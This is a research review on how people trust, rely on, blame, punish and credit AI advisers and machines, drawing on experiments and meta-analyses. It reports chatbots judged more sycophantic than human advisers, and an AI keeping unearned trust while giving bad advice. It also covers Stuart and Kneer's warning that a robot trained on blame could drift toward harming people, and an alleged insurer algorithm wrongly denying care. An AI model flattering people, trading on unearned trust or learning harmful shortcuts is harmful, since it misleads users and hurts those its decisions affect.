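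People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In the experiment with 671 people, participants knew that the algorithm's advice drew on 314 estimates and the human advice on one. To be as accurate as possible, they should have averaged their guess with the single person's, a weight of 0.50, and adopted the algorithm's figure outright, a weight of about 1. They gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but fell short of the ideal weight by 0.66 for the algorithm and 0.26 for the person.

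Other data suggest that the label effect Logg and colleagues found may depend on the wording or the task. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-examines an experiment by Vodrahalli, Daneshjou, Gerstenberg and Zou in which participants stated a belief, received advice labelled as a human's or an AI's, and stated their belief again. The advice was the same under both labels, and participants moved towards it by similar amounts. This doesn't refute Logg and colleagues, because the word "AI" may suggest something different from "algorithm" and the tasks were different too.

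### One's own estimate and professional forecasters

People chose the algorithm less often when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. Logg and colleagues tested this using Dietvorst and colleagues' task of ranking US states by number of departing airline passengers. Before seeing any data on the state, 403 people chose which estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the model's. When it was their own, 66% did. Confidence in the model was almost the same in both groups, but people had more confidence in their own estimates than in another participant's. The difference in choices therefore reflects people's opinion of themselves far more than their opinion of algorithms.

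Expertise also limited the effect. Logg and colleagues gave four questions to 301 people recruited online and to 70 professionals who worked on national security for the US government. One was the photograph question, and the other three were about the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online participants again gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source.

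This made the professionals' forecasts less accurate. Logg and colleagues scored each forecast by adding the squared errors for both possible answers, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.08 if it happens (0.2² + 0.2²), and the worst possible score is 2. The professionals and the online participants were about equally accurate with human advice, but the online participants were more accurate with algorithmic advice. The statistical evidence for this pattern is modest (p = .042).

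The advice also varied in quality. It gave Tesla a 20% chance of meeting its target, and Tesla missed it. It gave the British departure a 54% chance, and Britain did begin to leave. But it gave the sanctions only a 12% chance, and they came two days before the deadline, so anyone who had started with a higher figure would have done worse by following the advice. The professionals' loss is an average over these three questions. They also discounted human advice, so their behaviour looks more like a general reluctance to take advice than algorithm aversion.

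### How appreciation and aversion fit together

The experiments behind algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation put people in different situations, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Logg and colleagues' participants never learned how accurate the advice had been. Dietvorst and colleagues measured a loss of confidence that came from watching a model make mistakes. The same person could therefore give an algorithm extra weight at first and abandon it after seeing it err.

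The studies also differed in whom they compared the algorithm with. Most of Logg and colleagues' comparisons were with other people, while most of Dietvorst and colleagues' were with the participants themselves. The gap between 88% and 66% shows how much this alone can matter. It cannot fully explain the different results, though, because people also lost more confidence in the model than in the human forecaster when that forecaster was a stranger.

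A third difference is how studies measure reliance on advice. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 gives their own estimate a weight of 0.55. If they had to choose one estimate outright, they might well choose their own, and a researcher would count them as averse to the algorithm. On the weight measure, the same person counts as appreciative of the algorithm if they would have given a human adviser only 0.30.

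The human adviser's expertise also matters. In most of Logg and colleagues' experiments, the human advice came from ordinary participants with no special skill. They also discuss a 2006 experiment by Promberger and Baron in which people imagined themselves as patients and followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. This preference could reflect aversion to computers or respect for medical training.

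Seeing an algorithm err does not always stop people from giving its advice more weight, however. Logg and colleagues cite experiments by Dijkstra in which people agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when it came from an "expert system" than when it came from a person, and continued to do so after seeing the system err. Dijkstra's result suggests that seeing errors is not enough to produce the reaction that Dietvorst and colleagues found, though it is probably necessary.

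### Two meta-analyses of the preference for humans or AI

Two reviews in 2025 statistically combined the results of this kind of experiment. Both express preferences as Cohen's d, the difference between the average reactions to an AI and to a human, divided by the spread of individual reactions. Positive values favour the AI. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer an AI only if it seems more capable than a human at the task and the task does not call for personal treatment. To test this, coders rated each decision context on both conditions. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives sales forecasting as an example that meets both. Skin cancer diagnosis does not meet the second condition, since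 patients want a doctor who considers their particular circumstances even if the AI is as accurate.

When both conditions held, people preferred the AI (d = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred the human (d = −0.50). The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates the four combinations, here without eight outlying results:

| | Personal treatment not needed | Personal treatment needed |
|---|---|---|
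| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Either objection alone seems to be enough to make people prefer humans, because the preference was no stronger when both applied. The rule is only a tendency, though, since most effects in contexts that met both conditions were expected to fall between −0.14 and 0.67, a range that includes mild aversion. The ratings also came from coders who considered the context in general, so they cannot show what any participant believed about the AI.

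MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) presents this framework as a way to reconcile the 2015 and 2019 papers on aversion and appreciation, but the framework reconciles them only in part. Both papers used the airline task, so the need for personal treatment cannot explain why their results differ. Watching the model err may have made it seem less capable, which would fit the theory, but rating the task alone cannot measure that change.

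Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, d = −0.21. If reactions follow a bell curve, a random person judging the AI would still react more favourably than a random person judging the human about 44% of the time. *Descriptive Statistics*, their detailed results published online, gives an expected range of −1.20 to 0.78 for individual effects, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case.

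Much of the variation depends on what the AI is called and what it does. Aversion was strongest towards robots (−0.83) and weaker towards algorithms (−0.24), assistants (−0.22) and AI systems (−0.17). It was stronger in law and public safety (−0.45) than in business operations and management (−0.12). It was also stronger in studies from 2015 to 2019 (−0.42) than in those from 2020 onwards (−0.12).

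The average effect also depended on which human the AI was compared with. It was −0.27 for experts and 0.01 for non-experts. This supports the idea that Logg and colleagues found appreciation partly because they mostly compared algorithms with ordinary people. But that can't fully explain their positive effects, since the average for such comparisons was about zero.

Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, but the separate comparisons support this only weakly. Aversion was somewhat weaker when participants had money at stake (−0.16 versus −0.22) and when researchers measured behaviour (−0.14 versus −0.23), but neither difference was statistically significant. Field studies showed no reduction. The evidence is clearer that people were more averse when they judged both an AI and a human (−0.38) than when they judged only one (−0.19), and Qin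 and colleagues report a similar pattern.

Qin and colleagues' review found more appreciation for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues' review found the reverse. Zehnle and colleagues' finding is less secure because only 13 of their 440 effects involved robots, but the disagreement is a reason to be cautious in explaining either result.

Neither review separated reactions to good outcomes from reactions to bad ones, so neither can measure whether people's reactions to AIs and humans differ more after one than the other. An average of −0.21 could reflect the same mild dislike of AI after successes and failures, or no difference after successes and −0.42 after failures. Zehnle and colleagues did code whether the AI performed better or worse than the human, and found more aversion to inferior AIs (−0.53) than to superior ones (−0.11), but performance relative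 to a human is different from the outcome of a particular decision. Qin and colleagues include both the 2015 and the 2019 papers in their data, but have no variable for whether participants had seen the AI err. The studies in the two reviews end in 2022 and 2023, so they contain little about conversations with language models.

### When the AI writes the advice

Logg and colleagues could hold the advice constant because it was a single number. A language model also gives reasons, and people may respond to these as much as to the label. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) separated the two effects by varying both who wrote some relationship advice and who readers believed had written it. Readers tended to prefer the AI's text until they learned that an AI was involved. Qin and colleagues' theory would predict this negative effect of the label for such a personal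 subject.

People can also rate AI advice lower because of its content. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), 285 people in the United States rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten measures. Without labels, the expert advice was still rated higher on eight. A researcher who had compared only the labelled versions might have attributed the whole gap to algorithm aversion.

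People may think more highly of an AI adviser without acting differently. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants judged the chatbots more trustworthy, more convincing and more sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three conditions.

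### What feedback does to reliance on a language model

Jones and colleagues offer the best evidence on how an AI's record affects how much people rely on it. In their experiments, participants had four conversations with a language model that established its record, then a fifth in which it always disagreed with them.

In the first two experiments, participants were unsure of the answer to the final question. In one, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. They switched to the model's final answer 95% of the time if its four earlier answers had all been right, 80% if its record was mixed and 61% if all four had been wrong. In the other, 128 students did the same task without learning the correct answers, and the model's record made little difference to how often they switched (90%, 88% and 89%).

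The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and used a harder test. The final question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Participants who received feedback followed the accurate model 67% of the time and the always-wrong model 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the two models 38% and 48% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .351).

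These percentages count people who gave up a correct answer. The 67% therefore shows a downside of well-founded trust. Four good answers made participants much more likely to accept the model's first bad one. Feedback helped them judge how much to rely on the model in general, but it did not help them recognise when it was wrong.

Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" (LLM stands for large language model), with no argument. The hint persuaded 17% of people overall, while conversations persuaded 42%. When participants received feedback, a good record still raised the figure from 6% to 25%. People can evidently learn whether a source is reliable without rapport or explanation, but arguments make the source much more persuasive.

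The students without feedback did notice some errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the model disagreed with them, they accepted the accurate model's answer 83% of the time and the always-wrong model's 53%. Afterwards they judged that the accurate model had been wrong less often. Yet they followed both models equally on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that, without feedback, people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

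The fourth experiment compared the language model with human advisers, each with either a perfect or a mixed record. Across all five conversations, the model led the human advisers 83% to 65%. On the final question, having a perfect record instead of a mixed one raised agreement with the model from 55% to 90%, but it raised agreement with human advisers only from 45% to 51%.

This is not a matched comparison, although it looks like an outcome-dependent asymmetry. The researchers called both the human and the language model "an advisor". Of the people who talked to the language model, 94% guessed it was an AI, but 53% of those who talked to a person also thought they were talking to an AI. That belief made no clear difference to how often the human adviser persuaded them.

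The advisers also argued differently. The language model's messages were about four times as long as the humans', and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. Even when arguing for the correct answer, the human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations and the model in about 5%. Jones and colleagues suggest that this may explain the humans' smaller gain, since people may give an adviser little credit for a right answer supported by a false claim, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Another explanation is that people expect a machine to behave consistently and so treat its record as a better guide to its next answer. Only an experiment that gave identical arguments different labels could separate the two explanations.

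Jones and colleagues also did not test human advisers without feedback, so it remains unclear whether human advisers, too, lose no influence when their errors go unrecognised. Earlier experiments they cite found that people can sometimes tell good human advisers from bad ones without learning the correct answers. Those experiments used simpler advice, such as the year of a historical event, and an adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 is easy to recognise as unreliable. It is harder to judge an adviser by a fluent argument for one of two plausible answers.

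Most research on AI advice has left out feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only 10 told participants the correct answers. None compared groups with and without this information. When the AI explained its outputs, teams tended to do better than the better of the human or the AI alone if they received feedback (an effect of 0.30), and worse if they did not (−0.31). This comparison is between different studies, so something other than feedback may have caused the difference, and the estimate with feedback is too imprecise to rule out zero. But the pattern makes sense, because a plausible explanation is only useful to someone who can find out whether such explanations tend to be right.

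An AI can therefore lose trust over its errors only if people learn of them, and Jones and colleagues' results suggest that privately suspecting an error is not enough. The feedback in their experiments was immediate and indisputable, which is rare elsewhere. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice about a diet or a career may wait years for the result and never know how much the advice contributed. Reliance in these experiments was high from the first conversation, so an AI that gives bad advice on such matters could keep people's trust without having earned it.

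## Blaming a machine that acts alone and causes harm

People can lose confidence in an AI without blaming it, just as they can throw away a faulty thermometer without resenting it, because blame requires more than an error. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes blame as the result of several judgements, which people tend to make in the same order.

People first notice an event that breaks a norm, such as the poisoning of a village well. They then ask whether an agent caused it and, if so, whether the agent meant to. If it did, they consider its reasons, and a good enough reason reduces the blame. If it did not, they ask whether it had a duty to prevent the harm and whether it could have, which depends partly on whether it could have foreseen the harm. A farmhand who accidentally poisons the well with a new fertiliser deserves little blame if nobody knew of the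 danger, but much more if the bag carried a warning.

The agent in this sequence need not be human, so whether people blame an AI should depend on how they answer each question about it.

### How people apply these conditions to an AI

People sometimes judge machines by different norms than humans. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) found that people given a story about a moral dilemma blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed a human more for acting. In a typical dilemma of this kind, the agent can save several people by sacrificing one. This may be because people expect a machine to minimise deaths and a human to refuse to kill.

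The best evidence on causation and foresight comes from *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, 2025). The study gave 298 people a story about a patient whose clinician recommends a mental health service. The patient talks either to an AI assistant called BeBetter or to Ben, who works on a helpline, and harms herself a few hours later. Depending on the version, BeBetter or Ben calms her and guides her through breathing exercises, follows a script, or shows no care. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each person and system involved had caused the outcome, deserved blame for it and could have foreseen it.

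Participants rated BeBetter and Ben similarly on causation and blame, however caring the two had been. Yet when the therapist followed a script or showed no care, participants thought Ben was better able than BeBetter to foresee the outcome. On Malle and colleagues' theory, an agent that is less able to foresee an unintended harm should receive less blame for it, but BeBetter did not. Qiao and colleagues suggest that this may be a bias against AI. The study may also have been too small to detect a moderate difference in blame, since only about 50 people read each version. Despite the similar averages, individual participants disagreed about BeBetter. One wrote that it was a computer program and so "cannot carry ANY culpability", while others listed what it should have said to the patient.

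Stuart and Kneer's experiment with the polluting fertiliser is more informative about knowledge and intention. Participants rated how far Jarvis knew about the pollution and how far Jarvis wanted it. Neither rating differed significantly according to whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. Participants might have meant "knew" loosely, as when someone says that a thermostat knows the room is cold. To check, Stuart and Kneer showed them four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew, "knew" (in quotation marks), had information, and was aware. People speaking loosely should have preferred the weaker wordings for the robot, but participants' preferences did not depend on what Jarvis was. However, half of the participants had just read the sentence "Jarvis knows this", so many of them may have been repeating the story rather than expressing a view about robot minds.

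Stuart and Kneer cite work by Malle, Magar and Scheutz in which people blamed robots more than humans for certain harmful decisions, possibly because they did not accept the same justifications from a robot.

### Perceived mind and autonomy

Psychologists distinguish two mental capacities that people see in others. Agency is the capacity to think, plan and act intentionally, and experience is the capacity to feel pain, pleasure and emotion. In practice, perceived experience appears to affect blame at least as much as perceived agency does. Yet the conditions of blame seem to require only agency, since an agent could foresee and prevent harm without feeling anything.

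*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) gave 180 people stories based on real incidents, including one in which photo software labelled pictures of African Americans as gorillas. On average, participants assigned 8% of the responsibility to the AI, 40% to its programmer, 35% to the company and 17% to the government. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI assigned it a larger share. A one-point increase in perceived experience (the capacity to feel), on a seven-point scale, went with 4.1 more percentage points of responsibility for the AI, while a one-point increase in perceived agency went with 1.0 more. The average experience rating was 1.6, though, so hardly anyone thought the AI could feel much.

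These are correlations, and blaming an AI may lead people to describe it as more human. Joo therefore ran two experiments that changed how the story described the AI. In one, 163 people read about an AI that had censored important news or put high-status people first in the queue for a vaccine. Some were told that the AI was a tall 30-year-old man who liked coffee and had a dog. These details raised the AI's average fault rating from 2.4 to 3.0 out of 7.

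In the other experiment, 101 people judged an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. They assigned it 10% of the responsibility when it was described as having a name, playing the guitar and being able to "make intentional decisions", and 6% otherwise. This result is weak because it reaches the usual standard of significance (p = .04) only with the one-sided test Joo used, which ignores the possibility of a difference in the unexpected direction. The description also mixed signs of agency with signs of feeling, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

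People are also more likely to blame an AI that acts autonomously, meaning without step-by-step human control, according to studies Joo cites. This fits the theory, because people can more easily treat a machine that follows orders as somebody's tool. A human-like description raised the AI's share of responsibility from negligible to minor, but even the AI with a name and a guitar received far less than the company's AI management team, which received 30%.

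### The inverse outcome effect

Stuart and Kneer had expected people to blame the human Jarvis most, the company less and the robot least. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each factor in their experiment explained, as a percentage of the variation that the other factors did not explain. Stars mark statistically significant effects.

| Factor | Wrongness | Blame | Knowledge | Desire |
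|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of agent | 0.1 | 3.8* | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Whether Jarvis knew | 18.9* | 21.9* | 57.4* | 13.2* |
| Outcome | 1.8* | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Type of agent combined with outcome | 2.5* | 4.0* | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution affected participants' judgments far more than whether Jarvis was a robot or a human. On average, they judged the action wrong if Jarvis knew and not wrong if Jarvis did not, and this was equally true for the robot and the human. In this respect, participants applied the ordinary conditions of blame to a machine.

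In Stuart and Kneer's study, the type of agent had a small but clear effect on blame (p < .001), which does not quite fit their conclusion that participants did not generally blame the AI more or less than the other agents. When people in the area fell ill, the robot received less blame than the human or the company, whether or not it had known about the pollution. When nobody fell ill, the robot received less blame than the human if it had known. The company received about as much blame as the human throughout, so participants were willing to blame something other than a person and were lenient only towards the robot.

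The robot received less blame when it caused harm than when luck prevented harm, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. The evidence for this effect is much weaker than the evidence that people blamed the robot less than the human after real harm.

Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that people want somebody to answer for serious harm. If the robot takes the blame, the humans who put it to work may escape blame, so people hold back from blaming the robot and look for a human culprit. When luck prevents the harm, people have less need for a human culprit and blame the robot freely. A related idea is that people blame a culprit partly to deter others, which works on other employees but not on other robots. Both explanations assume that participants moved the blame to a human, but the experiment cannot show whether they did because the questionnaire asked only about Jarvis.

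Another possibility is that harm changed what people thought the robot had known. Participants who read that the robot knew about the pollution rated its knowledge somewhat lower if people had fallen ill (p = .053), and Stuart and Kneer suggest that this explains the reversal in blame. But the outcome's effect on knowledge ratings did not differ significantly among the three agents (p = .102).

Most later experiments can't test the reversal because harm occurs in every version of the story, including in Qiao and colleagues' comparison of therapists. *Blame games* (2025) comes closer because it varied how serious the error was. Its 250 participants felt stronger negative emotions towards a human who erred than towards an AI, after both minor and serious errors. This is consistent with the leniency towards the robot, but the study measured emotion rather than blame, and a minor error differs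 from a reckless act that happens to do no harm. A direct replication would need to compare a human and an AI doing the same thing, both with and without harm, and should include questions about the people behind the AI.

### Judging machines by outcomes and humans by intentions

A much larger body of experiments points the other way. Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, compared how people in the United States reacted to dozens of scenarios about human and machine actions. They concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. In their statistical models, judgements of a machine depended mainly on how much harm people saw in its action, while judgements of a human depended on both harm and intention. On this account, a robot that made people ill should receive more blame than one that did the same thing but, by luck,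 harmed no one.

The two findings may be compatible because they concern different comparisons. Stuart and Kneer changed the weather but kept the decision the same, so any difference in blame came from luck. Hidalgo and colleagues' models relate judgements to perceived harm across many scenarios, and actions that people see as more harmful are often also worse actions, with greater and more obvious risks. People could thus judge machines more severely for more harmful kinds of action without judging them more severely for bad luck.

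Blame also depends on the kind of wrong. Qiao and colleagues summarize earlier research, including Hidalgo and colleagues' book, as showing that people tend to judge humans more harshly for unfairness and AIs more harshly for physical harm and accidents. The pattern doesn't hold for all accidents, though. They also cite studies in which people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, and others in which people blamed humans more than AIs for air crashes.

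### Discrimination and moral outrage

Discrimination is the clearest case of leniency towards machines. People are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, a difference that Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) call the "algorithmic outrage deficit" in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. An employer who turns down women because he thinks little of them offends people by his motive as well as his decision, but few people believe that software despises the women it turns down.

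Matthias Forstmann and Isabel Sonder, psychologists at the University of Zurich, tested whether the deficit extends to bank loans. They recruited 310 people, mainly Swiss university students, as Dolan (2026) describes in *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer*. Each participant read one story in which a bank employee rated loan applicants from one to five stars and another in which an AI system did. Only the highest-rated applicants went on to a credit specialist. In both stories, an audit found that people with foreign-sounding names received fewer stars than equally qualified people with domestic-sounding names. Participants rated their anger, outrage and disgust, and felt less moral outrage at the AI than at the employee.

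Half of the participants also read why the AI or the employee was biased. The AI had learned from lending records covering decades when people with migration backgrounds earned less and lenders considered them less creditworthy. The employee had worked at the bank through the same decades. Explaining how the AI had become biased made people even less angry about its discrimination. Rules that require banks to explain their algorithms may therefore reduce public pressure to fix them.

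In *Algorithmic Discrimination Elicits Less Desire for Moral Punishment than Human Discrimination*, Xu, Yu and Peng (2022) found that people also wanted less punishment for discrimination by an algorithm than by a human. Across six experiments, they traced this leniency to the belief that algorithms lack free will. The desire to punish was stronger when the algorithm seemed more human, and among people who tend to see human qualities in things. This matches Joo's results, although Joo's stories had no human culprit for comparison.

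Some of this leniency is reasonable. An employee who acts out of malice commits a further wrong that software copying a pattern in old records does not. The leniency is harder to defend when it extends to the organisation. Bigman and colleagues found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person. Rejected applicants lose just as much in both cases, and a company chooses its software just as it chooses its staff.

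### Why the experiments disagree

The four experiments in the table each compare an AI with a human who did the same thing, and the results differ even so.

| Wrong | Participants | Measure | AI's rating relative to the human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution of groundwater | 513 | Blame | Lower, especially after harm |
| Failure to help a patient who then self-harms | 298 | Blame | No significant difference |
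| Discrimination in lending | 310 | Anger, outrage and disgust | Lower |
| Minor or serious error | 250 | Negative emotion | Lower |

Emotion and blame are different measures. A person can think a program is entirely at fault without feeling angry at it, because anger is partly a response to contempt or carelessness. In *Blame games*, perceived agency had no significant effect on how strongly people reacted, but perceived experience did. The gap between reactions to humans and to AIs was smaller among people who thought the AI had a greater capacity to feel. If emotions depend on perceived experience and blame depends on knowledge and control, people could feel much less anger at an AI than at a human but blame it almost as much.

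The stories also differ in whom else participants could blame. Stuart and Kneer mentioned the farming company that used the robot but did not ask participants about it. Qiao and colleagues asked participants to rate both the founder of the therapy service and the clinician who had recommended it. When Ben showed no care, he received much more blame than the founder who had trained him, whereas BeBetter and the founder who had developed it received similar blame. Participants who can blame a developer directly may have less reason to spare the AI to keep attention on human responsibility, which could explain why the robot received leniency and the AI therapist did not.

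Forstmann and Sonder's participants judged both the AI and the employee, while Stuart and Kneer's participants each judged only one agent. Seeing both encourages people to look for differences between them, and Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis found about twice as much aversion to AI in experiments where participants saw both as in experiments where they saw only one. The outrage deficit in lending may therefore be smaller among people who hear only about the AI, as most readers of a news story would.

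The AIs also had little in common. Jarvis was a robot that "can take his own decisions", BeBetter was a conversational assistant, and the lending system gave out stars. Since people blame autonomous and human-like machines more, some of the disagreement probably reflects how autonomous and human-like each story made its AI seem. None of these experiments varied the kind of wrongdoing, the measure and the description of the AI together, so they cannot show how much each contributed.

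### Paying to punish an algorithm

People can blame a robot on a questionnaire at no cost, and they might do so without caring whether it is punished. In a series of experiments with more than 6,000 participants, Eng and Yam (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, tested whether people would punish one. According to Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, participants gave up their own money to retaliate against unfair treatment, became about as angry with an algorithm as with a human, and punished the two equally often.

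This looks inconsistent with the research on discrimination, in which people felt less outrage at algorithms and less desire to punish them. The results may differ because readers of a story about loans are bystanders who have to imagine why the bank's software acted as it did, whereas people who have just received an unfair offer have a grievance of their own and may not consider motives. An unfair division of money is also unfair whatever the motive, which is less true of discrimination. Both explanations are guesses, because the experiments differ in several other ways.

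In Eng and Yam's first main study, participants were less satisfied that justice had been done after punishing a machine than after punishing a human. Two further studies reproduced only some of the results, and Eng and Yam conclude that punishing machines does not consistently restore a sense of justice the way punishing humans does.

The study also tested two reasons why punishing a machine might not feel like justice. If punishment is meant to send a message, the culprit must be able to understand it, and if it is meant as retribution, the culprit must be able to suffer. Participants' sense that justice had been done could be stronger if the machine sounded hurt or promised to make fairer offers in future. A company could easily exploit this, since a programmer can add an apology without changing how the system divides the money.

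People who punish a machine may also be trying to punish somebody behind it. *Social preferences toward humans and machines* reviewed more than 160 studies of how people cooperate with machines and found that the studies differ widely in what happens to the machine's earnings and in what participants are told about it. In an experiment with 1,198 people, participants reciprocated good or bad treatment much more strongly when they knew a human would receive the machine's money than when they knew nobody would. Paying to reduce an algorithm's earnings is therefore good evidence of hostility to the algorithm itself only if participants know that no person loses money as a result.

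Retaliation also depends on how human the machine seems, not only on whether a human benefits. *When your boss is a robot* (Yam, Goh and colleagues, 2022) found that workers were more spiteful towards robot supervisors that seemed more human. Human-like features also made machines more likely targets in Joo's experiments.

### Whether blaming a machine is a mistake

Stuart and Kneer point out that people's willingness to blame a machine does not make it a proper object of blame. In *Moral Zombies*, as summarized by Barrow (2022), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that machines are not proper objects of blame because algorithms are not sentient (they cannot feel anything) and only sentient beings can be moral agents. Véliz also thinks this explains why people do not intuitively hold algorithms to account. For example, when a Google image-recognition system proved racist, critics did not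 hold the algorithm liable. The experiments support this explanation only in part. People blame AIs less when they think the AIs cannot feel, but they still blame them to some extent.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* sets out an objection to autonomous weapons that the philosopher Robert Sparrow developed most fully. A sophisticated weapon might do something that neither its programmers nor its commanders chose, and the weapon itself cannot be responsible, so there would be nobody to punish for a wrongful killing. The argument depends on whether a commander can be held responsible for deploying an unpredictable weapon. If so, a human is to blame for the harm even though no human chose the victim.

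The law might instead punish a robot for the victim's sake. Mulligan's *Revenge Against Robots* considers what a legal system could offer people who seek satisfaction from the machine that hurt them. This justification holds even if the robot is not guilty, but only if punishing it satisfies the victim. Eng and Yam's results give reason to doubt that it reliably would.

The practical worry about blaming machines is that it lets the people responsible escape blame. In 2020, Stanford Medical Center included only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident doctors in its first round of COVID-19 vaccinations, while some administrators and staff who worked from home were on the list. Joo recounts that the hospital's leaders attributed the oversight to a "very complex" algorithm, and that protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks". But a person had decided what the algorithm should count, and others had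 decided to follow it. In Joo's experiments, a more human-like AI reduced the company's share of responsibility when participants had to divide a fixed 100%, but not when they could rate each party's fault separately. This suggests that people can blame an AI more without blaming its makers less.

In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Killoran and Park (2026) accept that an AI cannot be responsible, because it lacks intention, moral understanding and the ability to make amends. But they think it is wrong to dismiss blame of AI as scapegoating, because it can lead investigators to the people whose decisions produced the harm. In aviation and medicine, too, investigators can rarely trace every cause of a failure, but they can still hold people responsible for how they designed, approved and used a product.

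Killoran and Park sort complaints by the problem they suggest. When people say they have no idea how a system reached its decision, the complaint suggests a lack of transparency, which is mainly a matter for the system's designers. When people say the system overruled or ignored them, the complaint suggests that an institution has handed over too much authority. When people call the outcome unacceptable, the complaint suggests a breach of shared moral standards, which may involve regulators as well.

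The main example is a lawsuit filed in 2023 against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families of patients who had died allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care that doctors had approved. They also allege that it knew 90% of the algorithm's decisions were wrong and relied on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made every coverage decision. Anger would be misplaced if it stopped at the algorithm, but it could also prompt a court to ask who knew the error rate and who kept the system running.

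This is a sensible way to treat complaints, but Killoran and Park do not test whether each kind of complaint comes from the failure they associate with it. The experiments suggest that complaints are an unreliable guide to how an AI behaved. Giving an AI a hobby and a dog increased the blame it received for the same failure, and a truthful explanation reduced outrage at the same discrimination. So a hospital or bank that hears few complaints about its AI can't conclude that the AI is treating people well.

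Blame would be an even riskier guide if developers used it to train an AI directly. Stuart and Kneer warn that, if the inverse outcome effect is real, a robot trained on people's blame would receive a milder correction when its recklessness hurt someone than when it did not. Over time, this could steer the robot toward situations in which people get hurt.

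## Giving credit when an AI contributed to a good outcome

Suppose a doctor's AI system finds an early tumour and the patient recovers. People may give the AI credit for the recovery, and they may give the doctor less credit than if she had found the tumour unaided. The patient may also be less pleased to be approved for an expensive new drug if an algorithm made the decision rather than a consultant. Each of these reactions can occur without the others, and researchers have studied them in different experiments.

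### Credit for a warning that works

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, tested how much responsibility people give to an AI that only advises. In their story, a driver reaches a junction in poor visibility while a car with priority approaches from the right. An AI assistant in the driver's car warns by speaking in one version and by vibrating the steering wheel in another. The assistant is either active or inactive, and the driver either crashes or doesn't.

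Each of the 746 participants read one version. They then rated their agreement with statements that the driver or the assistant was responsible, using a slider from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). The table shows how the average ratings changed.

| Change in the story | Driver's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| AI active instead of inactive, crash happens | −28 | +47 |
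| AI active instead of inactive, crash averted | −43 | +137 |
| Crash averted instead of happening, AI inactive | +18 | −4 |
| Crash averted instead of happening, AI active | +3 | +86 |

When the AI was active, the outcome hardly changed the driver's responsibility rating, but it changed the AI's by 86 points. After a crash, participants rated the AI 68 points less responsible than the driver. When the driver avoided the crash, they rated the AI about 14 points more responsible than the driver, but Longin and colleagues don't treat this as a real difference (p = .116). Ratings of praise, blame and causal influence followed a similar pattern, so the AI received more praise for preventing a crash than blame for failing to prevent one. It made no difference whether the AI spoke or vibrated the wheel, and most participants described it as a tool.

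Much of this pattern, which Longin and colleagues call an outcome bias, may be sound reasoning about causes. The active assistant supports the driver in both versions, which differ in whether the driver avoids the other car. Similarly, if a smoke alarm wakes a family and they escape, it helped to save them, but if they sleep through it and die, it did not start the fire. People who judge the alarm more responsible for the escape than for the deaths are not making a mistake.

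The story had no human adviser, so the result also does not show that people treat AI advisers differently from human ones. The driver is not a fair comparison, because the driver controls the car and the assistant does not. Longin and colleagues cite research by Palmeira and others in which people held human advisers more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones. If a passenger who shouted "Stop!" would also have gained 86 points when the driver avoided the crash, the outcome-dependent asymmetry would be zero.

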